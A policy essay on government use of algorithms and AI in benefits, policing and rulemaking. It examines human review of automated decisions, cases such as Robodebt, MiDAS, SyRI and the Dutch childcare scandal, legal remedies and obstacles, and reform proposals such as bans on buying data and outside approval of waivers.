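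Not every study finds that people defer to machines. In the three experiments in *Human-AI interactions in public sector decision making*, participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. The 904 members of the public in the second experiment were more inclined to follow advice that matched stereotypes about a group, but the 1,345 civil servants in the third were not. The civil servants may have been unusually alert, because their experiment took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities relied on a discriminatory algorithm.

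### A trial in which people and software did better together

The best evidence that human judgement can improve on an algorithm comes from child protection. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, ran a randomised trial with 4,681 observations in an American county where teams of about five social workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For randomly chosen families, the teams could consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted how likely the child was to enter foster care, but they didn't have to follow it.

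Hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21% among children whose teams had the tool, although the teams investigated no more families overall. The teams did not simply investigate the children with the highest scores. Their notes suggest that, with the score, they no longer had to search through family history and had more time to consider recent changes. The researchers also estimated from simulations that the teams with the tool probably did better than the tool would have done alone. They could not test this directly because the law and practical constraints ruled out a group in which the algorithm decided.

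The social workers had advantages over a typical reviewer. They had information the algorithm lacked, discussed each case together, and had done this work before the tool was introduced. A clerk who receives a list of flags starts from the software's conclusion and usually works alone.

Reviewers who disagree with software aren't necessarily correcting it. *How do human child welfare workers respond to machine generated risk scores* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) found that caseworkers rarely changed a decision to match the score. The caseworkers explained that the algorithm gave too much weight to the past and lacked context. They might have been using good judgement or dismissing the tool out of habit. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and risk scores, reports that judges also often override the scores, and that in at least one study some judges did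 better than the algorithm's recommendations.

### Ten reviewers and 3,000 flags

Reviewers also need time. Suppose a benefits agency's software flags 3,000 payments a day as suspicious, and ten reviewers work seven hours each. That gives them 4,200 minutes in total, or 1.4 minutes per flag. A proper check might involve opening the file, comparing the income records and perhaps phoning an employer. If that takes 15 minutes, the team can check 280 flags a day, about 9% of the total. The table shows how this share depends on the length of a check.

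| Minutes for a real check | Flags checked in a day | Share of all flags | Reviewers needed to check every flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 3,000 | 100% | 10 |
| 5 | 840 | 28% | 36 |
| 15 | 280 | 9% | 108 |
| 30 | 140 | 5% | 215 |

If 20% of the software's 3,000 daily flags are wrong, it makes 600 mistakes a day. Reviewers who spent 15 minutes on each of 280 randomly chosen flags a day, and never made a mistake themselves, would catch about 56 of those mistakes. The other 544 or so would go through, and the agency could still truthfully say that it employs human reviewers.

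Reviewers could do better by concentrating on doubtful cases, if the software can identify them. The agency could also treat most decisions as automated and have reviewers check a random sample of 280 flags a day to estimate the error rate, so that an official with stop authority would learn if something had gone badly wrong. But a sample mostly protects future claimants, and it can miss errors that affect small groups. A group making up 2% of claimants would have only five or six cases among the 280.

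At least one official in Washington has already cited staff shortages as a reason not to require human review. Rudolf Rojas, the Agriculture Department official who called keeping a human in the loop "untenable", told a summit in October 2026 that "we just don't have the resources anymore", according to Will. He was talking about IT tools and AI agents, not decisions about benefits. He wanted agents to have minimal privileges and the department to monitor its networks continuously, and he would let agents run without a person only under a good risk-management framework. At the same event, a senior adviser at Customs and Border Protection supported keeping humans in the loop.

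His remark therefore doesn't show that any agency has stopped reviewing decisions about people. But OMB requires human oversight of high-impact AI regardless of staffing, so an agency as short-staffed as Rojas describes would have to flag fewer cases, request a waiver or break the rule.

### What gives an override meaning

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that determined how much help they received. Advisers could override it. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper by the EU's data-protection supervisor (EDPS), explains why this power had little effect. The advisers had too much work, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

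Besides time, a reviewer needs information that doesn't come from the software. An official can check a claim that someone has undeclared income against payslips, but can't check a risk score of 17 from the score alone. Explanations are a poor substitute for the underlying record. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants less accurately when they were given wrong recommendations with simple explanations. Some radiologists form their own view before they see the software's, which reduces its influence on them. A benefits office could do the same, although it would save less time than if officials started from the software's answer.

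The reviewer also needs real authority to overrule the system, which the Polish advisers had on paper. The AI Act's two-person check on remote biometric identification depends on both people being free to disagree with the match.

As the EDPS points out, reviewers can use their power to override a system only if they don't fear explicit or implicit consequences from their employer for doing so. A caseworker who wrongly rejects a fraud flag can be blamed for the mistake, while one who wrongly accepts a flag can blame the software. That alone may lead her to accept a flag she doubts. Managers can also discourage overrides without forbidding them, for example by setting a daily target for closed cases. Spatola (2026) argues in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that such targets make it rational for officials to defer to the system.

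Finally, someone has to measure how often reviewers reverse the software and whether they are right to. An outside audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. Officers may be rubber-stamping the system, or it may usually be right. If an independent check found that 20% of the recommendations were wrong, a 5% reversal rate would mean reviewers had left at least three-quarters of the errors uncorrected. If only 4% were wrong, a 5% reversal rate might be about right.

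Airports test screeners with software that inserts fictional images of weapons into the X-rays of bags and records whether the screener spots them. An agency could similarly test its reviewers by adding a few invented wrong flags to each reviewer's list, as long as it made sure they never affected a real claimant.

### Compared with officials working alone

Supporters of government AI can reply that officials also make many mistakes without it. The Los Angeles caseworkers got about half the questions wrong on their own. In California, most children whom investigators first confirmed as maltreatment victims between 2014 and 2019 had been the subject of an earlier report that nobody investigated. In the control group of the child-protection trial, social workers investigated Black children at much higher rates than other children, even after the researchers accounted for underlying risk. It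 is therefore fair to compare AI with the decisions officials would make without it. By that standard, even inaccurate software can help, since chatbots that were right only 53% to 73% of the time still raised the caseworkers' accuracy by 8 percentage points.

This is a good reason not to reject a tool merely because its reviewers miss errors, but it doesn't show that the reviewers are a safeguard. To find that out, an agency has to compare the software plus a reviewer with the software alone. Few agencies seem to have published such a comparison, and it is most needed from those that cite human review as a reason to leave a tool outside the rules.

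An average can also hide who bears the errors. Officials make different mistakes, so a claimant refused by one may do better with another, but faulty software makes the same mistake about everyone who fits its pattern, in every office that uses it. In the food-stamp experiment, wrong advice did the most damage on easy questions. So a claimant with a simple case that the software gets wrong may be worse off than before, even if the average claimant is better off. If the reviewer also misses the error, the claimant's remaining protection is an appeal, which helps only if she learns of the decision in time and someone who isn't relying on the same output hears it.

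## What courts, auditors and inquiries have done afterwards

Someone harmed by an error that both the software and its reviewer missed can still turn to a court, an auditor or a public inquiry, none of which needs an AI rule to act. This is the best argument against the claim that governments can deploy AI without accountability. The Fourth Amendment forbids an unreasonable arrest whether the officer relied on a face match or a rumour. A welfare office must follow the benefits statute, respect claimants' right to a hearing and avoid discrimination even if a computer did the work. These laws also cover simple programs outside OMB's definition of AI, and an agency can't exempt itself from them by signing a waiver.

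Bateman and Powles reply that such laws assume officials have roughly the same abilities as the people they govern. An official who misreads a statute might make a few dozen wrong decisions a week, and the first successful appeal can stop this. Software can repeat the same mistake tens of thousands of times before anyone hears an appeal. None of the four systems they audited scored more than two out of four for remedies.

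### Robodebt

Australian welfare recipients report their income every fortnight, because each payment depends on what they earned in that period. From 2015 the government checked those reports against annual figures from the tax office. If a recipient didn't supply payslips, the system could divide the annual figure by 26 and treat the result as their income for each fortnight.

Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 from July to December, loses her job, and claims benefits from January to June, correctly reporting no income. The formula spreads her earnings evenly over the year, at A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits. The government would then demand repayment, and she would have to disprove the debt, which sometimes required payslips that were years old.

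Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the law did not allow debts based on averaged income alone. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, began ruling that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department neither appealed nor changed its method, and because the tribunal did not publish such decisions, other claimants couldn't cite them. When Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, the government cancelled it, which left little to decide. The government conceded the legal point only in Deanna Amato's case in November 2019, and stopped relying on averaging alone that month.

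By then the government had claimed about A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts from some 433,000 people. In 2020 it agreed to repay A$751 million with A$112 million in interest, according to The Conversation. A new government set up a royal commission, an inquiry that can compel testimony and documents. In 2023 the commission called the scheme a "crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in InDaily's *Govt agrees to further $475m robodebt settlement* (2025). Its findings about what officials had known led the victims' lawyers to reopen the settlement.

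On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved another A$475 million in compensation. The New Daily (2026) reports that about 125,000 registered claimants will share it, an average of A$3,800 each, and puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. It also reports that some victims went without food or took their own lives. Anyone who did not register by 6 March 2026 gets nothing from the new settlement, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025).

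Kathryn Campbell, who had run the department responsible, resigned from a later government post in 2023. In 2024 an inquiry found that she and eleven other current or former officials had breached the public service's code of conduct.

Robodebt broke welfare law rather than exploiting a loophole in it. It also lacked a fail-safe, because when recipients didn't respond, the system raised a debt instead of pausing. The Federal Court case stopped the practice, but only the royal commission made officials explain why they had continued after the warnings.

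### Michigan's fraud findings

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency began using software called MiDAS to detect fraud. Like Robodebt, it could spread a person's earnings evenly over a period, in this case a quarter, and treat a mismatch with the earnings they had reported as evidence of fraud. It sent questionnaires to the people it flagged, often through online accounts they had stopped using, and gave them ten days to reply. If they didn't, it could issue a finding of fraud without any official looking at the case. The state then demanded repayment of the benefits plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, and took money from wages and tax refunds.

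The agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings in August 2015, after 22 months. A state review found that 85% of 40,195 fully automated findings were wrong, as were 44% of another 22,589 findings in which a person had played some part. Altogether the agency made roughly 44,000 false findings. (Many accounts give an error rate of 93%, which comes from an earlier review of a smaller batch.) The two groups may have contained different kinds of case, so the difference between them doesn't measure the value of human review exactly, but human review that leaves 44% of fraud findings wrong is a weak safeguard.

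Michigan refunded about $21 million and in January 2017 moved the agency's director to another job. People who sued in 2015 for compensation for bankruptcies and ruined credit had to wait much longer. The state argued first that they had sued too late and then that Michigan's constitution gave them no right to damages. The state's Supreme Court largely rejected the first argument in 2019 and rejected the second in 2022, by four votes to three. The state then settled for $20 million.

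Michigan also broke existing law, because the US Constitution requires notice and a chance to be heard before a state takes someone's property. As in Australia, the system treated people who did not respond as guilty. The courts eventually held the state accountable, but it spent seven years contesting whether its victims could be paid.

### Two Dutch cases

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used software to score applications for childcare allowance and pick out the riskiest for officials to check. For part of that time the software treated not having Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. If a parent couldn't prove a small part of the costs, officials often demanded the whole year's allowance back, which could come to tens of thousands of euros.

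Parents appealed, but the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, accepted the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. It later acknowledged that it had kept to this interpretation for too long. General law therefore failed to protect these parents even though they could go to court.

Journalists, a few persistent members of parliament and then a parliamentary inquiry exposed what had happened. The inquiry reported in December 2020 that parents had suffered an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned on 15 January 2021. The prime minister, Mark Rutte, won the election two months later and stayed in office. The state offered each victim at least €30,000, and by 2025 it had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. The data-protection regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million for processing nationality data unlawfully and in a discriminatory way, although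 the money only moved from one part of the state to another.

The scoring broke data-protection and discrimination law. The repayments are harder to classify because the highest court had approved them. Of the accountability forums Bovens describes, the political one worked best here, though most of the damage had already been done.

The other Dutch case went much better. A 2014 law let public bodies combine up to 17 categories of data, including work, debt, fine and housing records, in a system called SyRI that flagged people for possible fraud. Agencies used it in poorer neighbourhoods. Campaign groups and a trade union sued on behalf of the public, which Dutch law allows organisations to do. On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the law violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights, because outsiders could not check how the system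 worked or whether it discriminated. The government stopped using it and didn't appeal.

SyRI is the closest of these cases to a loophole, because a statute permitted the system with few safeguards. The court closed the loophole by applying a general right, and the claimants didn't have to prove that the software had wrongly flagged anyone. Proving that would have been very hard, because the government kept the risk model secret and no error rate ever became public.

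### Bridges and the police cameras

Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged South Wales Police after its cameras probably scanned his face in Cardiff in December 2017 and again at a protest the following March. The software compared passing faces with a watchlist and deleted the data of people who didn't match. At the Champions League final in June 2017, it produced 2,470 possible matches, of which 2,297 (93%) were wrong. The force scanned perhaps 500,000 faces in 2017 and 2018.

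Bridges lost in 2019, but in August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled for him on three of his five grounds. The force's policies left officers too free to decide whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras, so the scanning had no adequate basis in law. The force had also done a deficient data-protection assessment and never properly checked whether the software made more mistakes about women or ethnic minorities. The manufacturer had refused, for commercial reasons, to disclose its training data. The court found this understandable but held that it didn't excuse the police from their own duty to check.

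The missing limits on watchlists and locations were a gap, because no specific rule covered them, while the untested software and the poor assessment were breaches. An ordinary court ruled on all of this about three years after the first use. Bridges, who had not asked for damages, received a declaration that the police had acted unlawfully. Nobody resigned, and the force later resumed live face recognition under a new policy, as the judgment allowed.

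### The cost of waiting

| System | In use | People affected | Main fault | Forum that worked | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | 2015 to 2019 | About 433,000 | Breach, no fail-safe | Court, then royal commission | Refunds and compensation; one senior resignation |
| Michigan (MiDAS) | 2013 to 2015 | Roughly 44,000 false findings | Breach, no fail-safe | Courts | Refunds; $20 million settlement; director moved |
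| Dutch childcare scoring | From 2013, for six years or more | More than 40,000 parents | Breach | Parliament and press | Government resigned; at least €30,000 each |
| SyRI | 2014 to 2020 | Unknown | Weak statute | Court | System ended |
| South Wales cameras | 2017 to 2020, later resumed | Perhaps 500,000 scans | Gap and breaches | Court | Declaration; new policy |

These systems all started before the AI rules existed, so general law stopped them without help from those rules. That is evidence against the fourth premise, and a defender of existing law could add that two of the court cases closed loopholes as well as punishing violations.

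There is less evidence that these remedies work quickly. Robodebt wronged 433,000 people, and the department kept using averaging for 32 months after a tribunal first told it that the method was wrong. If the scheme affected people at an even rate, about 8,300 a month, roughly 266,000 of them received their debts after that ruling. The real rate varied, so the figure is rough, but it suggests that most of the harm could have been avoided without a new law if the department had applied the ruling to everyone in the same position.

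The sample is also biased in both directions. Famous cases are likely to be unusually harmful, so an ordinary system may do much less damage than Robodebt. But people can't sue over a system they never learned about, so the cases that reach a judgment make courts look more effective than they are.

### Suing an American agency

American courts can also provide a remedy. Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested in 2020 after a false face match, won a $300,000 settlement in 2024. The city also agreed that its police would no longer arrest people based on a face match alone. Suing a federal agency is harder, and hardest when its work is secret.

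A plaintiff first has to show an injury. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit company had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list that includes terrorists. The Supreme Court let 1,853 of them sue for damages because the company had sent their reports to others. The other 6,332 had only an inaccurate label in a file, which the Court held wasn't a concrete injury. Someone whom a government system wrongly scores as a risk might therefore be unable to sue until an official acts on the score. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Court held that lawyers and journalists who feared that the government was intercepting their calls couldn't sue, because they couldn't show that it was. People selected by a secret system will usually have the same difficulty.

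Immunity is the next obstacle. State officials can avoid paying damages unless they violated a clearly established right. Michigan's officials raised this defence, but in 2019 a federal appeals court rejected it at an early stage of the case because the right to a hearing was already clearly established. The defence is stronger for a detective who relied on a new technology that no court had yet considered. Suing federal agents personally for constitutional violations has become nearly impossible since *Egbert v. Boule* (2022), in which the Supreme Court rejected such a claim against a Border Patrol agent.

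That leaves the Federal Tort Claims Act, which allows some claims against the government, including for false arrest by its law enforcement officers. Claimants can't get a jury trial or punitive damages. The Act also excludes claims over officials' discretionary choices, which might well include the choice to deploy an unreliable app. A citizen whom ICE detained because of Mobile Fortify could perhaps recover damages for the agent's actions without the people who bought the app and set its match threshold ever having to explain their decisions in court.

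In security cases the government can also invoke the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security. Sometimes a case can't continue without that evidence. In 2011 three Muslim men in California sued over an FBI informant who they said had spied on their community because of its religion. In 2022, in *FBI v. Fazaga*, the Supreme Court held that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act had not displaced the privilege, and sent the case back to the lower courts.

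The Privacy Act of 1974 provides little compensation for misuse of personal data. In *FAA v. Cooper* (2012), a pilot sued for distress after officials compared pilots' licences with another agency's disability records and discovered that he had HIV. The Supreme Court held that the Act compensates only financial loss. A plaintiff must also prove that the violation was intentional or wilful. The Act doesn't protect foreign visitors, so most visa applicants couldn't use it against a faulty risk score.

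Courts have differed on trade secrecy. The Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS scores even though the maker kept the formula secret. But in 2017 a federal judge in Houston let teachers challenge performance scores from a vendor's secret software, because they couldn't check scores that might cost them their jobs. The school district settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they couldn't independently verify. Under the Houston approach, which resembles the one in *Bridges*, a vendor can keep its secrets, but the government may then be unable to use the product for decisions it has to justify.

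A well-funded plaintiff who knows exactly what the government did can still get a court to rule. Anthropic had rulings from two courts within seven months of the Pentagon's designation. A person who gets an unexplained refusal letter does not have Anthropic's lawyers and does not know what the government did.

### Review and appeal "when appropriate"

A quick appeal inside the agency might avoid most of these obstacles. In M-25-21, OMB requires agencies to give people affected by AI-enabled decisions "timely human review and a chance to appeal any negative impacts, when appropriate". It doesn't define "timely" or explain when an appeal would be inappropriate. It also doesn't require agencies to suspend the decision during the review, or to use a reviewer who hasn't seen the software's output.

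OMB lets agencies extend an appeals process they already have, which is sensible because claimants would gain little from having two. But many of Michigan's claimants lost their right to appeal because they didn't see the notice before the deadline. Robodebt's victims could appeal to a tribunal, and some won, but their wins didn't affect anyone else's debt. Both agencies could probably have claimed to satisfy OMB's wording. It might have helped to require proof that the person had received the notice, and to make the agency review similar cases after losing an appeal.

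Like the rest of the memorandum, the clause gives people no right to sue. A court might treat an agency's unexplained departure from its own policy as evidence of arbitrary conduct, but the claimant would need to bring the case under some other law. If an agency decided that appeals were inappropriate for a particular tool, only OMB or Congress would be well placed to object.

### An auditor without the records

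Auditors can investigate without an injured plaintiff, and they have a legal right to see records. A recent Government Accountability Office (GAO) audit about the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) depended on agencies respecting that right. President Trump set up DOGE in January 2025 to cut costs and modernise federal technology, and his order told agencies to give DOGE full access to their unclassified systems.

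In March 2025 GAO began examining what six agencies had done to protect those systems and the personal data in them. It published the results in September 2026 in *Congress and the Public Lack Assurance That Systems and Data Were Protected*. Four agencies reported that DOGE teams had access to more than 23 systems, which managed contracts, grants, staff records and finances, among other things. They didn't provide enough information for GAO to tell whether team members could view or change personal data. The Small Business Administration and the Department of Veterans Affairs didn't answer GAO's question about access.

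Evidence of safeguards was just as incomplete. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau provided evidence that six team members had received a privacy briefing and four had completed security training, but none that the others had. According to GAO, the Education Department supplied signed copies of its security rules for five of its six team members and ignored repeated requests for the sixth.

FedScoop's *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE's data practices* (2026) reports why agencies resisted the audit. Three cited pending litigation or the nature of the information. The general counsel of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration doubted that GAO had authority to audit at the request of a committee's ranking member, its senior member from the minority party. GAO replied that its right of access was clear and that it had routinely obtained and protected such information.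 The agencies' worry about litigation has some basis, since opponents in court could use what they disclosed. But if a lawsuit excused an agency from an audit, the most controversial projects would be the hardest to audit, because people sue over them most.

GAO found no proof that anyone had misused the data at these six agencies, and its audit covered access to data rather than AI. The audit is still relevant to AI because an auditor who can't establish who could open a database can't establish what they fed into a model. Where agencies did cooperate, GAO reached firm conclusions. At the National Labor Relations Board it found no evidence that DOGE staff had opened any of the staff-records systems they requested between April and July 2025. GAO's *Treasury Needs to Fully Implement Data Protection Controls* (2026) examined access to the systems through which most federal agencies make payments.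 It found that the Treasury had not fully applied its security controls and that one team member had failed to secure information properly. By September the Treasury had carried out none of the six recommendations.

GAO can sue an agency for records but has gained little from that power. It sued in 2002 to learn whom Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force had met, and a judge dismissed the case. In practice, GAO reports refusals to Congress, and the members who had requested this audit were in the minority.

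### Regulations drafted by AI

Governments also use AI to write rules, and a faulty regulation can harm people who never deal with the agency. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the Transportation Department planned to draft safety regulations with a version of Google's Gemini. The general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told staff that a draft shouldn't take more than 20 minutes and that the department wanted "good enough" rules. According to a staff member, the department had already used AI to draft a still-unpublished aviation rule. At a demonstration for more than 100 employees, the software produced a document that resembled a proposed rule but seemed to lack the regulatory text.

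A presenter said that staff would correct the errors, but the department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 lawyers. The food-stamp caseworkers also did badly at reviewing plausible drafts when their chatbot was wrong. Still, using AI to draft rules is less risky than using it to arrest people, because a proposed rule normally goes through public comment and further review before it binds anyone. Academics whom ProPublica consulted thought AI could help as a research assistant if staff supervised it closely and the department was open about using it.

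The Administrative Procedure Act requires agencies to disclose the important facts and assumptions behind a proposed rule, respond to significant comments, and give reasons that hold up in court. Ascher, in *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking*, argues that the Act may also require them to disclose how they used AI, because courts already require agencies to explain the computer models they rely on. Ascher's organisation, Governing for Impact, tested the idea by asking the government's personnel office which AI product it had used, with what prompts, and how staff had checked the output. Ascher concedes that the Act may not cover every use, since correcting grammar is different from deciding which studies matter.

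AI might also replace the thinking that the law requires of officials. An essay on the administrative law blog Notice & Comment cites an appeals court's warning that an agency can fail to consider comments if it relies on badly skewed staff summaries. An agency that let a language model summarise and answer the comments might run the same risk. According to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), former officials have warned that courts may overturn actions that involved AI. But courts usually judge an agency by the record it compiles and rarely let plaintiffs examine internal drafts, so courts may never learn that AI was involved unless it leaves visible mistakes.

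AI appears to have produced false citations in a case about grants to prevent teenage pregnancy. On 23 June 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services published new grant conditions that favoured teaching abstinence, and two counties and two non-profits sued. Techdirt's *Court Tells HHS To Stop Using AI To Cite Fake Studies* (2026) quotes the judge as saying that the department had cited studies that seemed not to exist or not to support its claims, "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". Of seven cited articles, two appeared to be invented and three were not in the journals named.

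On 19 August, 57 days after the department published the conditions, the court blocked them for the duration of the lawsuit. In *Hennepin County, Minnesota v. United States Department of Health and Human Services* (2026), the judge in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found the policy likely "arbitrary and capricious", mainly because the department had departed from what Congress intended without explaining why. Vermeule considers this standard loose enough to create a grey hole, but here the court used it to block the policy quickly, without any AI rule. The plaintiffs had advantages that welfare claimants lack, since the policy was public and anyone could look up the errors. However, the judge declined to restore grants the department had already cancelled, because a different court might have to decide those claims.

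## Proposals for closing the gaps

Courts stopped Robodebt and SyRI by applying existing laws. They can't do that when no law forbids what an agency does, such as buying someone's browsing history, or when lawmakers have exempted the agency. Closing these gaps requires new rules, which reformers have proposed for most of them.

### Bans on buying data

Two bills in Congress would restrict purchases of personal data. The older one, the *Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act*, was first introduced in 2021. It would bar police and intelligence agencies from buying location information, the contents of communications or account records about people in the United States and Americans abroad, if the data came from a phone company, an online service, or someone's device or account. The ban would apply no matter how many brokers had resold the data. Other government agencies couldn't buy the data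 and pass it to the police, and courts couldn't accept it as evidence.

Removing names wouldn't get around the ban, because a record would still count if someone could identify the person by combining it with other information. The ban would therefore cover more data as language models got better at matching anonymous records to people. The intelligence agencies' 2024 framework doesn't adjust in this way.

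The House passed the bill by 219 votes to 199 in April 2024, according to Nextgov's *House passes bill barring spy agencies, law enforcement from buying Americans’ personal* (2024), but the Senate did not take it up. In 2025 Montana became the first state to pass its own version, according to Bowman and Dwyer's *Vectors for Federal Access to Personal Data* (2026). A state law can stop Montana's police from buying data, but it cannot stop the FBI from doing so.

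In March 2026, two Democratic and two Republican senators introduced the *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026*. One of its titles has the same name as the older bill, but much of the content is different.

| | Bill the House passed in 2024 | Bill introduced in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal police | May not buy covered data | May not buy covered data |
| State and local police | May not buy covered data | May buy, but must report purchases every year |
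| Licence-plate records | Exempt | No specific exemption |
| What people post publicly | Exempt | Exempt if the seller swears it is public, except for location and biometric data |
| Searching for a particular person in data already held | No rule | Federal police need a court order, consent or a threat to that person's life or safety |

The 2026 bill does more to limit searches made through other agencies. It would bar a federal police agency from searching data that another government body had bought in a way forbidden to the federal agency, whether or not the federal agency had asked for the purchase. This would probably have stopped immigration agents from getting number-plate searches through local officers whose departments pay Flock. The office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren (2026), a House sponsor, says federal police would also need a warrant for people's search and chatbot records.

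Both bills leave gaps. A company could give an agency its data for free, although a court might treat the hope of a later contract as payment. The 2026 bill's rule on searches covers attempts to find records about "particular" people, so an analyst who asked a model which users of a public forum were likely to join a protest could argue that the rule didn't apply because the search was for a trait. The rule is stricter for datasets that mix data about Americans and foreigners. Agencies could buy these if they had no reasonable way to exclude the Americans, but they would have to design searches to avoid the Americans' data and destroy any that came up.

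The Biden White House opposed the older bill in its *Statement of Administration Policy* (2024), arguing that foreign adversaries and companies could still buy the same records, so Americans would gain no privacy. Like ODNI's version of the argument, this overlooks the government's power to arrest people, but it shows that a ban on government purchases is a poor substitute for a law restricting brokers. The Fraternal Order of Police wrote that the bill would destroy officers' basic ability to investigate murders and kidnappings. Since *Chatrie*, police have needed a warrant to compel a company to hand over location history, so for that data the bill would mostly extend the same rule to purchases. Police would lose more in investigations that use other bought records and have no suspect yet.

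### The fight over Section 702

The 2026 bill depends on a separate dispute over renewing Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant, including their communications with Americans. Section 702 expired in June 2026, but existing court orders let collection continue until 17 March 2027 (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). Senator Ron Wyden, the bill's main sponsor, wants reforms in return for a renewal. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, reports a plan to attach a renewal to the annual defence bill before the new Congress meets. Jim Himes, who is in line to chair the House Intelligence Committee, wants to act before then because he expects "a very different 702" next year.

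Reformers would lose most of their leverage if the plan succeeded, even if the renewal were short. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center says in Ball's *Congress is on the verge of enabling AI mass surveillance* (2026) that the court's certifications last twelve months, so a six-month extension would in practice allow about eighteen months of collection. She also warns that AI weakens the existing limits, which restrict searches that use an American's name, email address or phone number. If a model analysed the whole collection without using any of these to search, the government could argue that it hadn't searched for anyone.

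The 2026 bill would cover any search with a significant purpose of retrieving information about people in the United States, even if the search didn't use a name. Agencies would have to log which officer caused each automated search, so an inspector would know whom to question.

Congress could also use its control over spending. In May the House Appropriations Committee adopted an amendment that would stop the FBI, the Drug Enforcement Administration, the Marshals and the firearms bureau from spending money on such data, according to the office of Rep. Adriano Espaillat (2026), who proposed it. The amendment doesn't name ICE. That agency's contract with Thomson Reuters prompted EPIC's *Close the Commercial Data Broker Loophole* (2026), a letter in which a group of organisations urged two Senate committees to pass the older bill. Spending limits like this usually expire with the budget they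 belong to.

### Narrower security exemptions

National governments in Europe can regulate their security services even though the AI Act doesn't. Danes je nov dan, a Slovenian digital rights group, has asked its government to do this. Its proposals, summarised in EDRi's *The AI Act isn’t enough* (2025), would narrowly define when a use of AI serves national security, so that police couldn't justify putting cameras over a protest as security work. Slovenia would also list all public-sector AI, including systems for policing and national security, in a public register, and would immediately suspend any system that violated fundamental rights.

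The definition of exempt purposes would matter most, because the AI Act lets an agency initially decide whether it is exempt. A national law could list those purposes and leave everything else under the ordinary rules. But an agency could still score protesters and call it counter-terrorism, so someone outside the agency would have to check the claim.

The Slovenian proposals are weaker on this point. They call for "robust and transparent" authorisation when police search recorded footage for faces, but do not explicitly require the person who authorises the search to be independent. Under Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister's warrant to intercept communications generally takes effect only after a judge has approved it. A similar rule could require a judge to approve each new kind of AI system that a security service wants to use on the public, but not every search.

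The best objection is that an agency afraid of exposing its methods might describe its systems in the public register too vaguely to be useful. A closed register like the AI Act's would avoid most of this problem. Neither register would stop an agency from obtaining results from a foreign partner that had no such rules.

In the United States, the simplest proposal would be to restore the Biden administration's safeguards for national security AI in a statute, which a later president couldn't rescind. Just Security calls those safeguards an important step forward but says they gave agencies too much discretion. A statute that copied them would last longer but wouldn't make oversight more independent.

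### Outside approval for waivers

Tom Bowman's objections to the clause that lets DHS waive its own bans amount to a proposal for every agency. Someone outside the agency would approve each waiver, the agency would publish it with reasons, and it would expire unless the outsider renewed it. OMB's M-25-21 already requires agencies to recertify waivers yearly and publish a summary, so the main additions would be outside approval and automatic expiry.

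An agency's own chief AI officer is a weak check on waivers, partly because the job varies so much between agencies. Langevin notes that some of these officers are career officials with technical staff, while others are acting in the post or combine it with unrelated work. OMB could approve waivers instead, but the White House controls OMB and has told agencies to adopt AI faster. An inspector general would be more independent but could hardly audit a waiver they had approved. A small board whose members serve fixed terms might work better if Congress funded it.

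Other rules let officials act first in an emergency and justify themselves soon afterwards, which answers the usual objection that outside approval would be too slow. European police have 24 hours to request approval for urgent live facial recognition, and Wyden's bill would give officials 14 days to explain an emergency search to a court and to Congress. A hospital could keep its alarm running on the same terms.

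Making waivers stricter would probably push more officials to decide that a tool isn't high-impact, or to call it a pilot, so the rule would have to cover those decisions too. An outside reviewer who spent a week on each of the 46 tools that DHS took out of the high-impact category would need about a year, which seems affordable for a department with more than 200,000 employees.

### Naming the safe state before purchase

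Most rules on fail-safes leave open what a system should do when it fails and who may switch it off. In the Nextgov commentary *The government is buying AI faster than it is assigning authority*, Arthur Sidney, a lawyer and former congressional chief of staff, argues that agencies should decide who may switch a system off before they deploy it, and that someone should be able to do so without first consulting the legal, purchasing and technical offices. Sidney also calls for records of who approved a system and on what conditions, and for contracts that guarantee the agency access to logs and test results, and notice of changes.

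Such a duty could also require the agency to specify the safe state before it buys the software, while it can still negotiate easily. The vendor would then have to show that the product could reach that state.

The named official might become a scapegoat, like the detective in Detroit. An agency could reduce this risk by also recording who chose the software and who set its limits. The official would need regular reports on error rates to know when to use the power.

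A rule that applies at purchase would not cover software an agency builds itself, or AI that a vendor adds in a routine update to a product the agency already uses. The rule would work better if it applied before first use, and again before any update that changes what the system decides.

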